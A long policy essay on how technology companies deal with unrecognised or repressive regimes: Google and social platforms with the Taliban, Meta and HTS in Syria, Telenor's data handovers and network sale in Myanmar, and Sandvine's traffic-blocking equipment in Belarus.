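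Locking an account also guards against coerced logins, which refusing to hand it over does not. The Taliban did not necessarily need Google's cooperation to read a ministry's mail, because they could force a former official to enter his password. Once Google had locked the account, the password no longer worked, so there was no use in threatening him for it. This probably did more to protect the people named in the emails than any statement about who owned the accounts.

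For the first few months, sanctions law was also a reason to withhold the accounts. In September 2021, giving the Taliban control of a ministry's email might have counted as a service to a sanctioned group, although Google did not cite that as its reason. General License 20 later removed most of that legal risk by authorising dealings with the ministries, but people named in the old messages were still in danger. A company could protect them by giving a ministry new, empty accounts and keeping the old mail sealed, although the ministry would still lack its payroll and tax records. The company could also release particular records after checking them for names, but doing this for two dozen institutions would take a lot of work by people who read Dari and Pashto.

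The same power should also worry governments that have not been overthrown. A state that keeps its email with a foreign provider depends on that provider's judgement, and on the laws of the provider's home country, when its own authority is in doubt. Afghans who feared the Taliban had reason to welcome this dependence in 2021, but a legitimate government facing a mistaken or hostile sanctions decision would not.

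### What has changed since Russia recognised the Taliban

In July 2025 Russia became the first state to recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government. China exchanges ambassadors with them but says this is not recognition. Facebook had promised to respect the international community's view, and recognition by one state clearly doesn't establish such a view. But Facebook never said whether recognition by a number of states, a decision on the UN seat or a change of policy in Washington would. Russia's decision also had no effect on the American sanctions.

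The Taliban's control of Afghanistan is now much harder to dispute. In late 2025, the United Nations' *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) described them as "the de facto authorities" and found that they had continued to consolidate power. It also found a measure of peace and stability, from which women, girls and some minorities benefited far less than others. Platforms no longer have reason to wait and see whether the Taliban will last, but they still have reason not to help the Taliban repress people.

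The platforms' policies on the Taliban have changed less than the circumstances have. In December 2025 Anderson said that X's approach had stayed relatively consistent after Elon Musk bought the company, so it still judged Taliban accounts mainly by their conduct. Meta and YouTube do not appear to have lifted their bans. Anderson said the two approaches had become "a little more confused and blended over time", as companies that start from the sanctions list make exceptions for particular content. One platform can therefore still accept a notice from an Afghan ministry that another would delete because of who posted it.

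The Taliban have become a larger obstacle to Afghans' use of social media than any American company. They ordered a ban on TikTok in 2022, cut off the internet nationwide for about two days in autumn 2025, and soon afterwards restricted some content on Facebook, Instagram and other platforms. In June 2026, The Express Tribune's *Afghanistan's Taliban government imposes smartphone ban on government officials* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Taliban had banned smartphones for their own officials, though an Afghan outlet quoted the communications ministry denying it. These restrictions weaken Mujahid's complaint about free speech. They also reduce the good that an exception for ministries could do, because Afghans who can't open Facebook won't see a public health notice posted there.

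American companies still get mixed signals from their own government. General License 20 was meant to reassure them that ordinary business with Afghanistan was lawful. But Hakimi's *Washington Warns US Companies Over Dealing With Taliban-Ruled Afghanistan* reports that the State Department urged them in September 2026 to exercise extreme caution, after former US official Zalmay Khalilzad attended the signing of an energy deal between a Saudi group and the Taliban. A platform's lawyers could read the licence as permission to restore a ministry's page and the warning as a reason to leave it down. The page would earn the company almost nothing, so it will probably stay down unless someone at the company is responsible for considering what Afghans lose.

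## A proposed rule for governments that nobody recognises

Scott Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, has proposed a middle course between Facebook's ban on the Taliban and Twitter's willingness to host them. Under the "de facto authorities rule", which Anderson published in December 2025, a platform would serve an unrecognised regime only to the extent that the regime does a government's work. The Taliban's water authority could have a page for warning people about a contaminated well, but that would not entitle the Taliban to a page for their movement. Anderson wrote the rule for social media companies and thinks other private companies might be able to use it too.

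### The newspaper post behind the proposal

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that girls' schools and women's colleges in Afghanistan would reopen in March, citing the Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the post had only about 300 views. A Facebook user started to report it but didn't finish, and the incomplete report triggered an automated check that sent the post to a human reviewer. The reviewer removed it the same day for praising a terrorist organisation. Meta then stopped the page's administrator from posting publicly for three days, and from advertising or broadcasting live for longer.

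The administrator appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first. The post then went into a queue for correcting mistaken removals, but nobody reviewed it. Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers for that queue in mid-2022. Meta restored the post in February, after the Board picked the case.

Meta's rules allowed news reporting about listed groups, so the Board readily overturned the removal. It was more concerned about why two reviewers had got it wrong. Under Meta's internal guidance, they had to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group. An announcement that girls would return to school arguably does that, even though the Taliban never kept the promise. The Board told Meta to narrow the definition, tell reviewers clearly that news reports can include positive statements, and assign more people to correcting mistakes.

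The Oversight Board had also asked the public what principles should guide Meta in changing a group's designation once the group forms or replaces a government. The Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* includes an answer from law students at Humboldt University in Berlin, who suggested looking at both international recognition and how firmly the group had established its institutions, because recognition alone could be arbitrary. The Brennan Center wanted Meta to concentrate on violent content instead of on dangerous groups.

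The Board did not choose between these answers. It said Meta's unannounced exceptions for Afghan ministries showed that the company itself had seen a need for "a more nuanced approach" to a listed group that overthrows a government and takes territory. Anderson says this passage prompted his paper. He reads it as a call for something less binary than a ban, which is a little generous, since none of the Board's seven recommendations dealt with a regime's own accounts. But he noticed a real gap, because the Afghan education ministry still had no right to post its term dates after a ruling that gave an Indian newspaper a clearer right to quote the Taliban on schools.

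### The legal argument

According to Anderson's *Recognition and the Taliban's De Facto Future* (2024), a state without a recognised government may own property abroad that nobody has legal authority to use, and foreign firms hesitate to sign contracts that a court might not enforce. Afghanistan, for example, has lacked a broadly recognised government for almost half of the past 50 years.

If a regime controls the whole country, lawyers call it a general de facto government, even if other states do not recognise it. Those states must still accept that its actions can create rights and obligations for the country, as Anderson explained in Lawfare in 2021. He thinks there is a strong argument that the Taliban qualify, but many politicians do not want to concede even this status.

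Anderson therefore turns to an older and narrower category, the local de facto authority, a body that other states treat as the government only for particular functions. Anderson and Rozenshtein discuss two American precedents. In one, the Supreme Court had to decide after the Civil War whether to uphold years of marriages, property sales and court judgments under Confederate state governments, which the United States had never recognised. It upheld ordinary acts of government but rejected those intended to further the rebellion.

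The second precedent shows what can happen without such a rule. The United States did not recognise the Soviet government until 1933, sixteen years after the revolution. Until then, the Soviet government could do business in America but could not sue anyone who defrauded it there. Edwin Borchard, an international lawyer who opposed this policy, did the most to develop the idea of local de facto authority, partly to remedy such results.

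To identify an authority of this kind, Anderson uses the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The Commission is the UN body that codifies international law. In Anderson's account, a company would ask four questions:

- Is the situation urgent enough that somebody has to act?
- Is there no other body that could do the job?
- Is it something that governments traditionally do?
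- Is the regime doing it even-handedly?

The closest provision is Article 9, but it fits imperfectly. It was written to decide when a state is responsible for what a group does, whereas Anderson uses it to decide what a group may do on the state's behalf. Its text does not mention even-handedness. Lawyers also disagree about whether it covers rebels whom the state's own authorities opposed. The legal study *Attributing the Conduct of Private Actors II* distinguishes Article 9 from the case of a general de facto government, which exercises the full range of government functions without answering to another government. The Taliban fit that description fairly well. A company could still adopt the four questions as its own policy, but it couldn't claim that international law requires them.

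Anderson's examples of qualifying functions are warnings about a Covid-19 outbreak, unsafe water or fighting in an area. He would also look to international standards. If experts tell every government to do something, and the regime is doing it in the recommended way, a company has good reason to treat it as government work. He accepts that the Taliban still couldn't do many things on the platforms.

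### How the rule fits with sanctions

Anderson claims only that companies can "substantially" reconcile the rule with sanctions. He relies partly on the disputed exemption for the exchange of information. He also thinks a company could defend a limited exception by showing the government that American courts did much the same for the Confederate states.

General License 20 also supports his view. The Charity & Security Network quotes Treasury guidance under which an aid group could fund Afghanistan's education ministry without this counting as a payment to the Taliban. The U.S. Treasury Department (2022) still forbade most direct payments to a sanctioned minister.

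But the Treasury sorts payments by institution, while Anderson would sort services by function. The Treasury's licence treats the interior ministry as a governing institution. Anderson's rule would cover the ministry's traffic notices but not its appeals for help in finding the Taliban's opponents.

### Three examples

Suppose the Taliban's health ministry wants to announce that cholera has reached a district and people should boil their water. This is an easy case because every government issues such warnings, and the World Health Organization can publish the same advice but can't close a well. The ministry would fail the test of even-handedness only if it warned some communities but not others.

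The platform should let the ministry post the warning. It is less clear whether the ministry should get a permanent page or permission for a single post, which Facebook gave it twice in 2021. A permanent page seems better, because people need to know where to look before an outbreak starts. The platform would then have to keep checking what else the ministry posted there.

A notice ordering women out of government offices is harder to judge. Governments decide who works for them, and in Afghanistan only the Taliban can give the order. But the order is not even-handed, and it conflicts with the human rights standards that Anderson would use as a guide, so the platform should not carry it as a public service.

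But women need to know about the order, since a woman who arrives at work unaware of it could be in danger. Anderson's rule does not clearly settle this. The Board's 2022 ruling helps because it protects newspapers and other users who report Taliban announcements. Where the Taliban control the press, though, such reports might not reach everyone affected, so a platform could reasonably leave the notice up with a label. It is also unclear whether a platform should remove the ministry's whole page over one such notice. The Civil War cases suggest judging each act separately, which would mean removing only the post.

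A request for a list of former officials is different because the regime wants data from the company. Suppose the finance ministry asks its old email provider for the names of everyone on its payroll before August 2021. The ministry might want to pay pensions, which would pass Anderson's test, or to find people who had worked with the Americans, which would fail it. It could use the same wording for either purpose.

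The ministry might also describe the request as counter-terrorism. ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, notes that a Taliban government would have counter-terrorism duties, including sharing information across borders, but would have to carry them out within human rights law. A company can't verify any of this from abroad and should probably refuse. Its best reason is that people might get hurt, which companies should consider under the UN Guiding Principles. Anderson's rule helps a company decide whether a body is acting as a government, but it doesn't settle whether to hand over the data, because even a fully recognised government can ask for data that would get people killed.

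### Syria after December 2024

Syria is a test of the idea with another listed group, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. The UN had listed HTS as a terrorist group, and the United States had designated it a Foreign Terrorist Organization. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in early 2025 and ordered HTS to dissolve.

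Meta had listed both al-Sharaa and HTS. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) reports that on 25 February 2025 Meta told its reviewers to let users share al-Sharaa's statements, speeches and interviews, but only those he gave as interim president. Support for HTS remained banned.

This was close to Anderson's approach in separating the office from the group. Meta went further than he would, since it allowed anything the president said officially, whether or not it served a public need. But it made no similar allowance for anyone else in the transitional government, where many former HTS members held senior posts. On 20 May it began to allow any reference to al-Sharaa, including praise.

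Users did not learn of the February guidance until the Board announced its Syrian cases that month. The Board objected that people could not follow a rule they did not know about. It also found that Meta's reviewers had an unpublished list of subjects, including ceasefires, disaster relief and local community services, on which users could mention listed groups. So Meta already had something like Anderson's list of functions, but applied it to what users said about a group, not to the group's own accounts.

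Reviewers still made mistakes. One user replied to a comment about HTS by saying that the group had helped drive out Assad and linking to its Wikipedia article. Meta acknowledges in *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (2025) that it removed the reply in error and restored it after the Board asked.

The Board's main ruling, in October 2025, concerned two posts from the last days of the war. On 28 November 2024, a self-described journalist posted a video in which an HTS commander told Assad's soldiers that they could "be killed, flee or defect". The other post, from 7 December, showed al-Sharaa with an extract from a speech urging his fighters not to waste a bullet "except in the chests of your enemy, for Damascus awaits you". Meta removed each post within minutes. HTS entered Damascus on 8 December.

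All the members agreed that both posts broke Meta's rules on listed groups and on incitement, but a majority ordered Meta to restore them as newsworthy. The majority reasoned that Assad controlled the traditional media, that civilians needed to know where the war was heading, and that the fighters did not need Facebook to tell them to attack. They also noted an imbalance in Meta's rules, which allowed calls for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies. This meant that only Assad's side could threaten its enemy on Facebook, although his forces and their allies had caused the vast majority of the deaths.

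A minority replied that the posts relayed orders to kill and contained little that would help anyone stay safe. They added that in Hun Sen's case, the Board had warned Meta against excusing threats as newsworthy. They were probably right that Syrians could find better updates elsewhere, but "Damascus awaits you" was still useful news for someone living in Damascus the day before.

Anderson's rule would not have protected either post, because urging soldiers to attack is not a public service. His rule helps only once a group begins to govern, and civilians may need to hear from it before then. But the Syrian case supports his view that companies have more legal freedom than they usually claim. Meta let users share the Syrian president's messages for more than four months before the United States revoked HTS's designation in July 2025, though that was a smaller step than giving HTS an account.

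The Board asked Meta to create a public process for relaxing, during a war, its ban on sharing listed groups' messages, and to study how the ban affects civilians' safety. Meta agreed to assess the first request but did not expect to do formal research for the second, according to its *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), last updated that December.

### Objections and Anderson's replies

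Some critics think that any service helps a regime look legitimate. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote several letters opposing even de facto acknowledgement of the Taliban, arguing that it would strengthen them. The Humboldt students also worried that readers might give a terrorist group's announcements the same standing as a government's.

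Anderson replies that a company can accept one function without accepting the regime. That distinction works in law, but it may be less convincing to someone scrolling past an official-looking ministry page. His stronger argument is about who a ban harms. In his 2024 chapter, he argues that non-recognition makes it harder for the Taliban to provide services that ordinary Afghans rely on. In return, he expects the Taliban to show that they can perform the functions in good faith.

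A regime's functions may also be impossible to separate. A water authority that works well makes the regime more popular, and the same police force directs traffic and arrests dissidents. Anderson answers that courts have drawn such lines before, but the Supreme Court did so after the Confederacy had lost, with evidence from both sides. A content reviewer has to do it quickly, while the regime is still in power, and Meta's reviewers could not reliably tell a news report about schools from praise of the Taliban. The rule would work better if a small specialist team approved accounts in advance than if ordinary reviewers had to apply it to each post.

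The third of Anderson's four questions, whether governments traditionally do the job, is usually easy to answer. The second, whether any other body has a claim to do the job, may be harder. In Myanmar, a company could hardly say that none does, because a rival government claims the same ministries.

Companies would therefore still be making political judgements. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, told The Christian Science Monitor that platforms do not want to decide which groups are legitimate. Anderson would prefer governments to use the UN to agree on a list of functions that the Taliban may validly perform. If they don't, he thinks companies can act by themselves, preferably after agreeing on common standards. He points out that companies already make such exceptions case by case.

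ITIF proposed in 2021 that the US government lead the drafting of voluntary guidelines, with advice from technology companies. That would give the companies some political cover, but it would also tie global platforms more closely to one government's foreign policy. Under either plan, a company would still have to decide whether a particular ministry was acting even-handedly. That is a narrower question than who governs Afghanistan, and the company could publish its answer with its evidence.

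## Telenor in Myanmar: customer data and the sale of a network

Unlike Facebook, Telenor had people and equipment within the junta's reach. At the time of the coup on 1 February 2021, its Myanmar subsidiary had about 18 million customers, 734 employees and data centres that soldiers could enter. Telenor stayed for nearly 14 months, gave the junta customers' records on request, and then sold the network to a buyer that took on a partner with close ties to the junta.

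The Norwegian state owns 54% of Telenor, according to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, filed the 2021 complaint about the sale on behalf of 474 Myanmar groups, all anonymous for their safety. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025), which answers that complaint, is the most detailed independent account of the case. The Contact Point worked without Telenor's confidential risk assessments because it accepted only evidence it could share with both sides.

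### A phone company under military rule

Telenor began operating in Myanmar in 2014, when many foreigners expected the country to become a democracy. In a letter to the Contact Point, Telenor (2025) quoted a consultancy that had found Myanmar "on a positive trajectory" before Telenor entered the country. The Norwegian government was also hopeful and encouraged companies to invest.

The army's campaign against the Rohingya in 2017 was a later warning of how brutal it still was. In January 2021 another consultancy, Article One, reported that the authorities' demands on Telenor had become more frequent and severe over the past year. Telenor was told to shut down the internet, block independent news sites and hand over customers' data. It was still working out how to respond to the report when the army seized power.

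At about two in the morning on the day of the coup, armed soldiers forced their way into Telenor's data centres, and in Mandalay they ripped out cables. Telenor set up a crisis committee, which in early March agreed on four priorities: keeping staff safe, keeping the network working, being as open as possible about the military's orders, and safeguarding the operations. The list did not explicitly include customers' safety, although customers could use a working network to call a doctor or reach encrypted apps. Telenor had initially published the orders it received, but had already stopped on 14 February, after learning that further disclosures could have serious consequences for its staff.

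### The requests for customer records

The junta wanted historical customer data, meaning records that the company already held. Andersrød (2026), in *Myanmar-saken*, lists call logs, names, addresses and customers' last known locations. The records did not include the content of calls or messages. Police in democracies use such data to investigate serious crimes, and Telenor had been supplying it in Myanmar for years. The Norwegian National Contact Point published the company's own figures:

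| Year | Requests for historical customer data | Share that Telenor met |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 | 86% |
| 2020 | 97 | 94% |
| 2021 | 153 | 96% |

In 2014 there had been only nine. Under Telenor's manual, staff were supposed to send unusual or dangerous requests up the hierarchy, if necessary to the chief executive. But the Contact Point found that after the coup, the company met all of the junta's requests for historical data.

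If Telenor met every request after 1 February, that is hard to reconcile with the 96% figure for 2021. That figure implies about six refusals during the year, all of which would have to have come in January. At the 2020 rate of about eight requests a month, Telenor would have refused most of January's requests, which seems unlikely for a company that had met 94% the year before. Perhaps the two figures count compliance differently. The Contact Point does not explain the gap, but by either figure Telenor met nearly all of the junta's requests.

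The number of people affected was much larger than the number of requests, because a single request could cover several customers and phone numbers. In August 2025, NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, reported that the junta had received data on about 1,300 customers after the coup, and that nearly 500 customers risked arrest if Telenor handed over their data. Telenor did not dispute the numbers when the Contact Point gave it a chance to comment on the coverage.

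### The claims about Zeya Thaw and Aung Thu

Zeya Thaw was a well-known rapper and lawmaker who opposed the junta. His widow, Tha Zin, read in a newspaper on 25 July 2022 that the junta had hanged him. She and other claimants are now suing Telenor. *Myanmar Customers Sue Telecoms Giant Telenor for Sharing Private Data of Dissidents* (2026), from the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal group that supports the case, sets out their allegations.

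By their account, the military asked Telenor on 31 October 2021 for the logs of a phone number he owned. Telenor's staff in Myanmar wrote in an internal assessment that disclosure would probably lead to his arrest. They told headquarters in Norway they would comply, and handed the logs over. Soldiers arrested him in Yangon on 18 November, and in January a closed court sentenced him to death.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. The timing is suggestive, especially since call records can show where a phone has been. But the junta could also get data from other phone companies, banks and apps. The Contact Point did not examine individual cases, though it thought Telenor's records had probably been "part of a puzzle" that the authorities used to find and persecute people. It may be impossible to prove that soldiers used the logs to find Zeya Thaw, but the alleged assessment should be easier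 to prove because it would exist in writing. The assessment also matters more for judging Telenor, since it would mean that staff foresaw the arrest and the company complied anyway.

The claim about Aung Thu, a civil society activist, concerns his conviction. Police arrested him for sedition on 5 September 2021, but the authorities withdrew the case. On 22 September the military asked for his phone data. Telenor's subsidiary allegedly referred the request to headquarters and then complied, despite an internal assessment that this would infringe his human rights. Police re-arrested him at the prison gate as he was released on 17 October, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison under terrorism laws. He says he never saw the evidence against him, so his lawyers can only infer that it included the phone data.

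The claimants say they have evidence that headquarters recommended handing over the data in several cases. They do not know whether any request went higher than the risk assessment team there. If the claim is true, Telenor can't attribute the handovers to frightened local staff alone, though people at headquarters may have been just as afraid for the staff's safety.

### Why Telenor refused one demand and met the other

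The junta also wanted Telenor to activate lawful intercept, equipment that lets a state listen to calls or locate phones in real time. Telenor called this a "red line" and says it never activated the equipment.

Telenor's refusal to activate its lawful intercept system began before the coup. The company had identified lawful intercept as a human rights risk before it bid for a licence, and says it entered Myanmar on the understanding that the authorities would need something like a court order to use it. Myanmar never put those safeguards in place. In 2018 the EU and then Norway imposed sanctions on intercept equipment, which ruled out the software updates Telenor would have needed to run its system. After the coup, the junta ordered every operator to activate its system by a deadline. When Telenor refused, the authorities stopped key foreign staff from leaving the country.

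Three things probably explain why Telenor treated call records differently from intercept. With intercept switched on, the junta could have monitored any customer without sending the company a request. Sanctions law gave Telenor grounds to refuse intercept, whereas local law required it to hand over records. And senior managers could refuse intercept in one standing decision, but somebody in Myanmar would have had to refuse each request for records. Telenor had told local employees not to oppose military orders if they felt their lives were in danger.

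These differences are real but matter little to somebody the junta is already looking for, because a list of the people he calls and the last place his phone connected may be enough to find him. By holding to its red line, Telenor protected its 18 million customers from open-ended surveillance, but it did very little for the 1,300 whom the junta had picked out.

Telenor's refusal to turn on the equipment was also less firm than it sounds. The company had bought, installed and tested the equipment, and made it "ready for use". It has since said that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the junta had threatened its employees. So Telenor could refuse only for as long as the junta was willing to wait, and this was a large part of why the company decided to leave.

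### Returning the licence, shutting down or selling

Telenor considered three ways out. In its letter, Telenor explains why it rejected two of them:

- It could return its licence to the state. Telenor thought the military would refuse to accept it, leaving the company stuck in the country.
- It could shut the network down and walk away. Customers would lose their service, staff and contractors would lose their income in a country close to civil war, and the military might imprison or kill employees in retaliation.
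- It could sell. The network would keep running and most people would keep their jobs. Telenor says this was also the only way to get a guarantee that its foreign staff could go home.

The military had made clear that it wanted a sale, so Telenor describes the choice as forced. That seems broadly right, since Telenor and the complainants agreed during mediation that every option carried severe risks for customers and staff.

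None of the three would have removed the customer records by itself, and Telenor also considered deleting them. Its data centre was in an area under martial law, and it kept the records on physical tapes as well as in digital form. Deletion would have taken so long that soldiers would probably have noticed, and Telenor feared that they would execute the employees responsible without trial. By contrast, the Taliban could not reach the Google engineers who locked the Afghan ministries' mailboxes that summer. Not deleting the records is probably the easiest of Telenor's decisions to defend.

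Telenor's other argument is weaker because it deals only with future calls. Telenor says that customers' privacy would have been no better under any of the options, because they would have had to move to operators facing the same orders. An independent study that Telenor funded as part of the mediation gives this some support. It advised readers in 2024 to assume that intercept was probably active on all four of Myanmar's mobile networks. But a customer who switched operator in 2022 still left years of records with whoever bought Telenor's business.

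### The buyer, its partner and the price

On 8 July 2021 Telenor announced that it was selling the whole subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. Telenor had few potential buyers, partly because the network included equipment under sanctions. It chose M1 because it was an international buyer with telecoms experience and planned to stay in Myanmar. When SOMO's complaint arrived later that month, Telenor defended the sale partly by arguing that it would preserve a fourth operator independent of the military.

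This justification lasted about four months. By November it was clear that the junta would probably approve the sale only if a local company took a majority of the shares. M1 found Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with publicly known links to the junta, according to the Norwegian National Contact Point. The Myanmar Investment Commission gave its final approval in March 2022. In its announcement, Telenor (2022) said the authorities had required M1 to have a local co-owner after the deal closed. Telenor therefore sold every share to M1 on 25 March and never dealt with Shwe Byain Phyu, which was to become the majority owner.

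Telenor checked Shwe Byain Phyu's background, including human rights and sanctions issues, but decided that the findings did not change much because any owner would have to obey the junta. The Contact Point replied that an owner close to the junta would be more inclined to help it actively and would have no interest in protecting customers. The Contact Point had the stronger argument. Telenor itself had put off activating intercept for years under a legal system that gave it no right to refuse, which shows that it matters who owns a network.

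Reports of the price differ because some count only the payment at closing. Telenor announced a total price of $105 million and received $50 million of it at closing. The remaining $55 million was to follow in equal instalments over five years, or $11 million a year. The Contact Point uses the $105 million figure. In a later account of the sale, Telenor (2024) gave only the $50 million closing payment as the price.

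The lower figure is more realistic, because Telenor did not book the deferred money in its accounts, citing the uncertain situation in Myanmar. Even that figure overstates Telenor's gain, because the buyer also got the cash in the subsidiary's bank accounts. Telenor's cash fell by about 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner despite the 450 million it received at closing, which implies that it left behind nearly 2 billion kroner, more than four times the closing payment. Telenor does not seem to have made the sale for the money. But the sale also gave a company with links to the junta most of a national phone network, which came with more cash than the buyer paid for it.

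### Whether staff safety could always come first

In its most important finding, in December 2025, the Contact Point criticized Telenor's rule that employees' safety came before everything else. It accepted that protecting staff is a core part of respecting human rights, and it had no reason to question how serious the dangers were. But it thought it "improbable" that the risk to staff outweighed every other risk in all circumstances and at all times. It found that Telenor should have compared the danger a particular step posed to employees with the danger to customers if the company did nothing. Under the OECD Guidelines, Telenor could not systematically put one group first.

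Telenor (2025) disagreed. It accepted that a company must consider everybody at risk, but maintained that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives in direct danger. It also complained that the Contact Point had missed critical facts by not considering confidential information.

Telenor is surely right on its narrow point, since nobody should order an engineer to defy soldiers. The Contact Point, which did not ask for that, objected to a general rule that, as far as it could tell, had kept Telenor from even looking for ways to help customers without getting anyone killed. It was vaguer about what Telenor could do once a request about a named person had arrived. Telenor could have tried to warn the customer, for instance, but only a few employees would have known about the request, so the junta might have worked out who had talked. The Contact Point could not judge such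 risks well because it had not seen the assessments.

The finding is more convincing on measures for customers in general. Telenor gave them no advice before or after the coup on protecting themselves from misuse of their records, and gave no help to those most at risk. It had taught people about internet safety, but mostly in general terms. Advice about what a phone company stores, and for how long, would have helped an activist decide whether to get a new number. Telenor could have given this advice before the coup with little danger to anyone.

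The Contact Point found other failings in how Telenor handled the sale:

- It did no thorough new human rights assessment when it learned that M1 would need a local majority owner. The one written assessment that the Contact Point received, from November 2021, covered abandonment and insolvency rather than a sale.
- The contract did not require M1 to have any human rights policies. M1 expressed an ambition to continue Telenor's work, but only orally.
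- Telenor counted at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar during 2021, but the Contact Point saw no specific sign that it had consulted the people in most danger. It did not enter mediation with the 474 groups until June 2022, after the sale.

The Contact Point wanted Telenor to help repair the harm by supporting a fund for the digital security of people in Myanmar. The complainants had proposed $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, to pay for things like secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor thought the scheme should only raise awareness of digital risks, and the mediation collapsed in 2024 largely over this disagreement. In its reply to the findings, Telenor promised to keep exploring the idea but did not name a sum.

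### What a better exit would have required

A responsible exit limits the harm to the customers, staff and others whom a company leaves behind. By the time Telenor's committee met in February 2021, the company had lost most of its options for limiting that harm. The Contact Point found that Telenor had not considered a return to full military rule and had no exit plan. With earlier planning, several things might have gone differently.

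Keeping fewer records before the coup would have protected Telenor's customers more than anything the company could do afterward. The military could not have obtained call logs that Telenor had already deleted, and routine deletion would not have exposed its engineers to trial in a military court. The Contact Point suggested looking for ways to store less data, though Myanmar's rules may have limited how much Telenor could delete.

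Telenor could also have planned for its employees. The UN human rights office now advises companies in unstable countries to arrange compensation and transition plans in advance. Telenor offered some people in high-risk roles jobs elsewhere in the group, but had to organise this during the crisis. If it had been able to move the people who handled the records out of the country quickly, it might have been freer to refuse, although the junta could still have punished the colleagues and relatives who stayed.

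The intercept equipment is harder to judge. Telenor installed a system it had resolved not to switch on, and the new owners received it in working order. Leaving it uninstalled would have been safer for customers, but the authorities had been pressing operators for years, and Telenor might have lost its licence. With an exit plan, the company would at least have had to consider what would happen to the equipment if it had to leave.

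Stricter terms in the contract with M1 would probably have achieved the least. The Contact Point wanted them, and Telenor could easily have asked for them, but it is hard to see who would have enforced them against a majority owner with ties to the junta. The local-partner condition came too late for Telenor to do much about it. If Telenor had abandoned the deal in November 2021, its foreign staff would still have been stuck in Myanmar. The Contact Point criticised how Telenor assessed the sale, but did not say Telenor should have left in a different way.

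Telenor objects that, until 2022 or 2023, human rights standards did not formally call for companies to plan their exit before entering a country. The Contact Point left open whether the Guidelines strictly required this at the time, so it may be unfair to say that Telenor broke a rule by having no plan. But Telenor had decided never to activate intercept in a country where the army was still powerful and the authorities kept asking for it, so even without a guideline it had reason to know that it might one day have to leave.

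### The class action and the police investigation

The Contact Point can't award compensation, so some former customers have gone to court. On 8 April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, filed a class action against Telenor's parent company in Norway. It seeks €9,000 for each customer whose data the subsidiary shared. The claimants know of at least 1,253 phone numbers, which would bring the total to €11,277,000 if each number counts as one customer. Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* puts the claim at no less than 130 million kroner, and the claim could grow as the claimants identify more people. Tha Zin and Aung Thu are also seeking damages for financial losses.

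The claimants argue that the parent company either failed to stop the disclosures or knowingly authorised them. Telenor denies liability, saying that local law required it to comply and that it had no real choice. Gulf Times' *Myanmar clients sue Norway's Telenor for giving data to junta* quotes the company as saying, "We could not play Russian roulette with the lives of our employees." Telenor added that the military alone was responsible for how it treated its own people. A court might accept that staff were in danger and still ask whether headquarters did everything it could to keep the data from the junta.

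On 17 September 2026 the Asker and Bærum District Court let the case go ahead as an opt-out class action, which covers all the affected customers except those who withdraw. Telenor had wanted each customer to sue separately. That would have ended most of the claims in practice, since many customers may not know that the junta has their data, and suing openly could be dangerous for anyone still in Myanmar. The court has not decided whether Telenor is liable.

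Telenor appealed on 16 October. *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (Hasselgård and Nordahl, 2026) reported that the claimants called the appeal hypocritical. The claimants filed their response on 2 November, the latest step in SOMO's timeline of the case.

Police searched Telenor's headquarters on 15 September, the same week the district court acted, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor is now a formal suspect in two investigations, though prosecutors have not indicted it and no individual is under investigation. In one, the national criminal police suspect it of aiding crimes against humanity by repeatedly giving customer data to the junta between the coup and the sale.

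The other investigation, by Norway's security police, is about the intercept equipment. The police suspect that Telenor broke sanctions law by including it in the sale without the foreign ministry's permission. Telenor had cited the same sanctions as a reason not to switch the equipment on. It could hardly have dismantled the system while the junta was watching, but applying to the ministry would not have endangered anyone in Myanmar, at least if the application stayed secret. The security police had at first found no reasonable basis for an investigation, but the national prosecuting authority sent the case back to them. The foreign ministry filed one of the two complaints behind the case, although the Norwegian state is Telenor's majority owner.

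A verdict is probably a long way off. Line Gjerstad Tjelflaat, a lawyer whose doctorate partly covered parent companies' responsibility for human rights harm by their subsidiaries, expects the criminal investigation to take years. Seglsten (2026), in *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år*, compares the case with that of the oil company Lundin. Lundin's accusers reported it in 2010 for complicity in war crimes, and the judgment was not due until 2026.

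## Sandvine in Belarus: a supplier that ended its contract

In September 2020, Sandvine, which makes equipment for managing internet traffic, ended its licence with a Belarusian state agency in a single announcement. Five weeks earlier, the agency had used Sandvine's equipment to block websites during a disputed presidential election. Sandvine could leave quickly because it had sold a product and somebody else ran the network, whereas Telenor took nearly 14 months to leave Myanmar, partly because it ran a network there. But because Sandvine didn't run the Belarusian network, it also could not switch the equipment off.

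### How the equipment reached Minsk

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each with a destination address. An ordinary router reads the address and passes the packet on. Sandvine's equipment does "deep packet inspection", which means it looks further into the packet to work out which website or app the data belongs to. It then lets the packet through, slows it down, redirects it or blocks it, according to the network operator's rules. Operators use such equipment to stop viruses, prioritize urgent traffic and block child abuse images. Operators can block a newspaper's website in the same way, by adding its address to a list.

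AppLogic Networks, which succeeded Sandvine in 2025, argues that every firewall can block sites and that critics wrongly treat the technology as sinister in itself. It has a point, but Sandvine also advertised blocking. According to Bloomberg's *U.S. Company Faces Backlash After Belarus Uses Its Tech to Block Internet*, Sandvine boasted in its marketing materials that a customer could "blacklist" up to 150 million web addresses.

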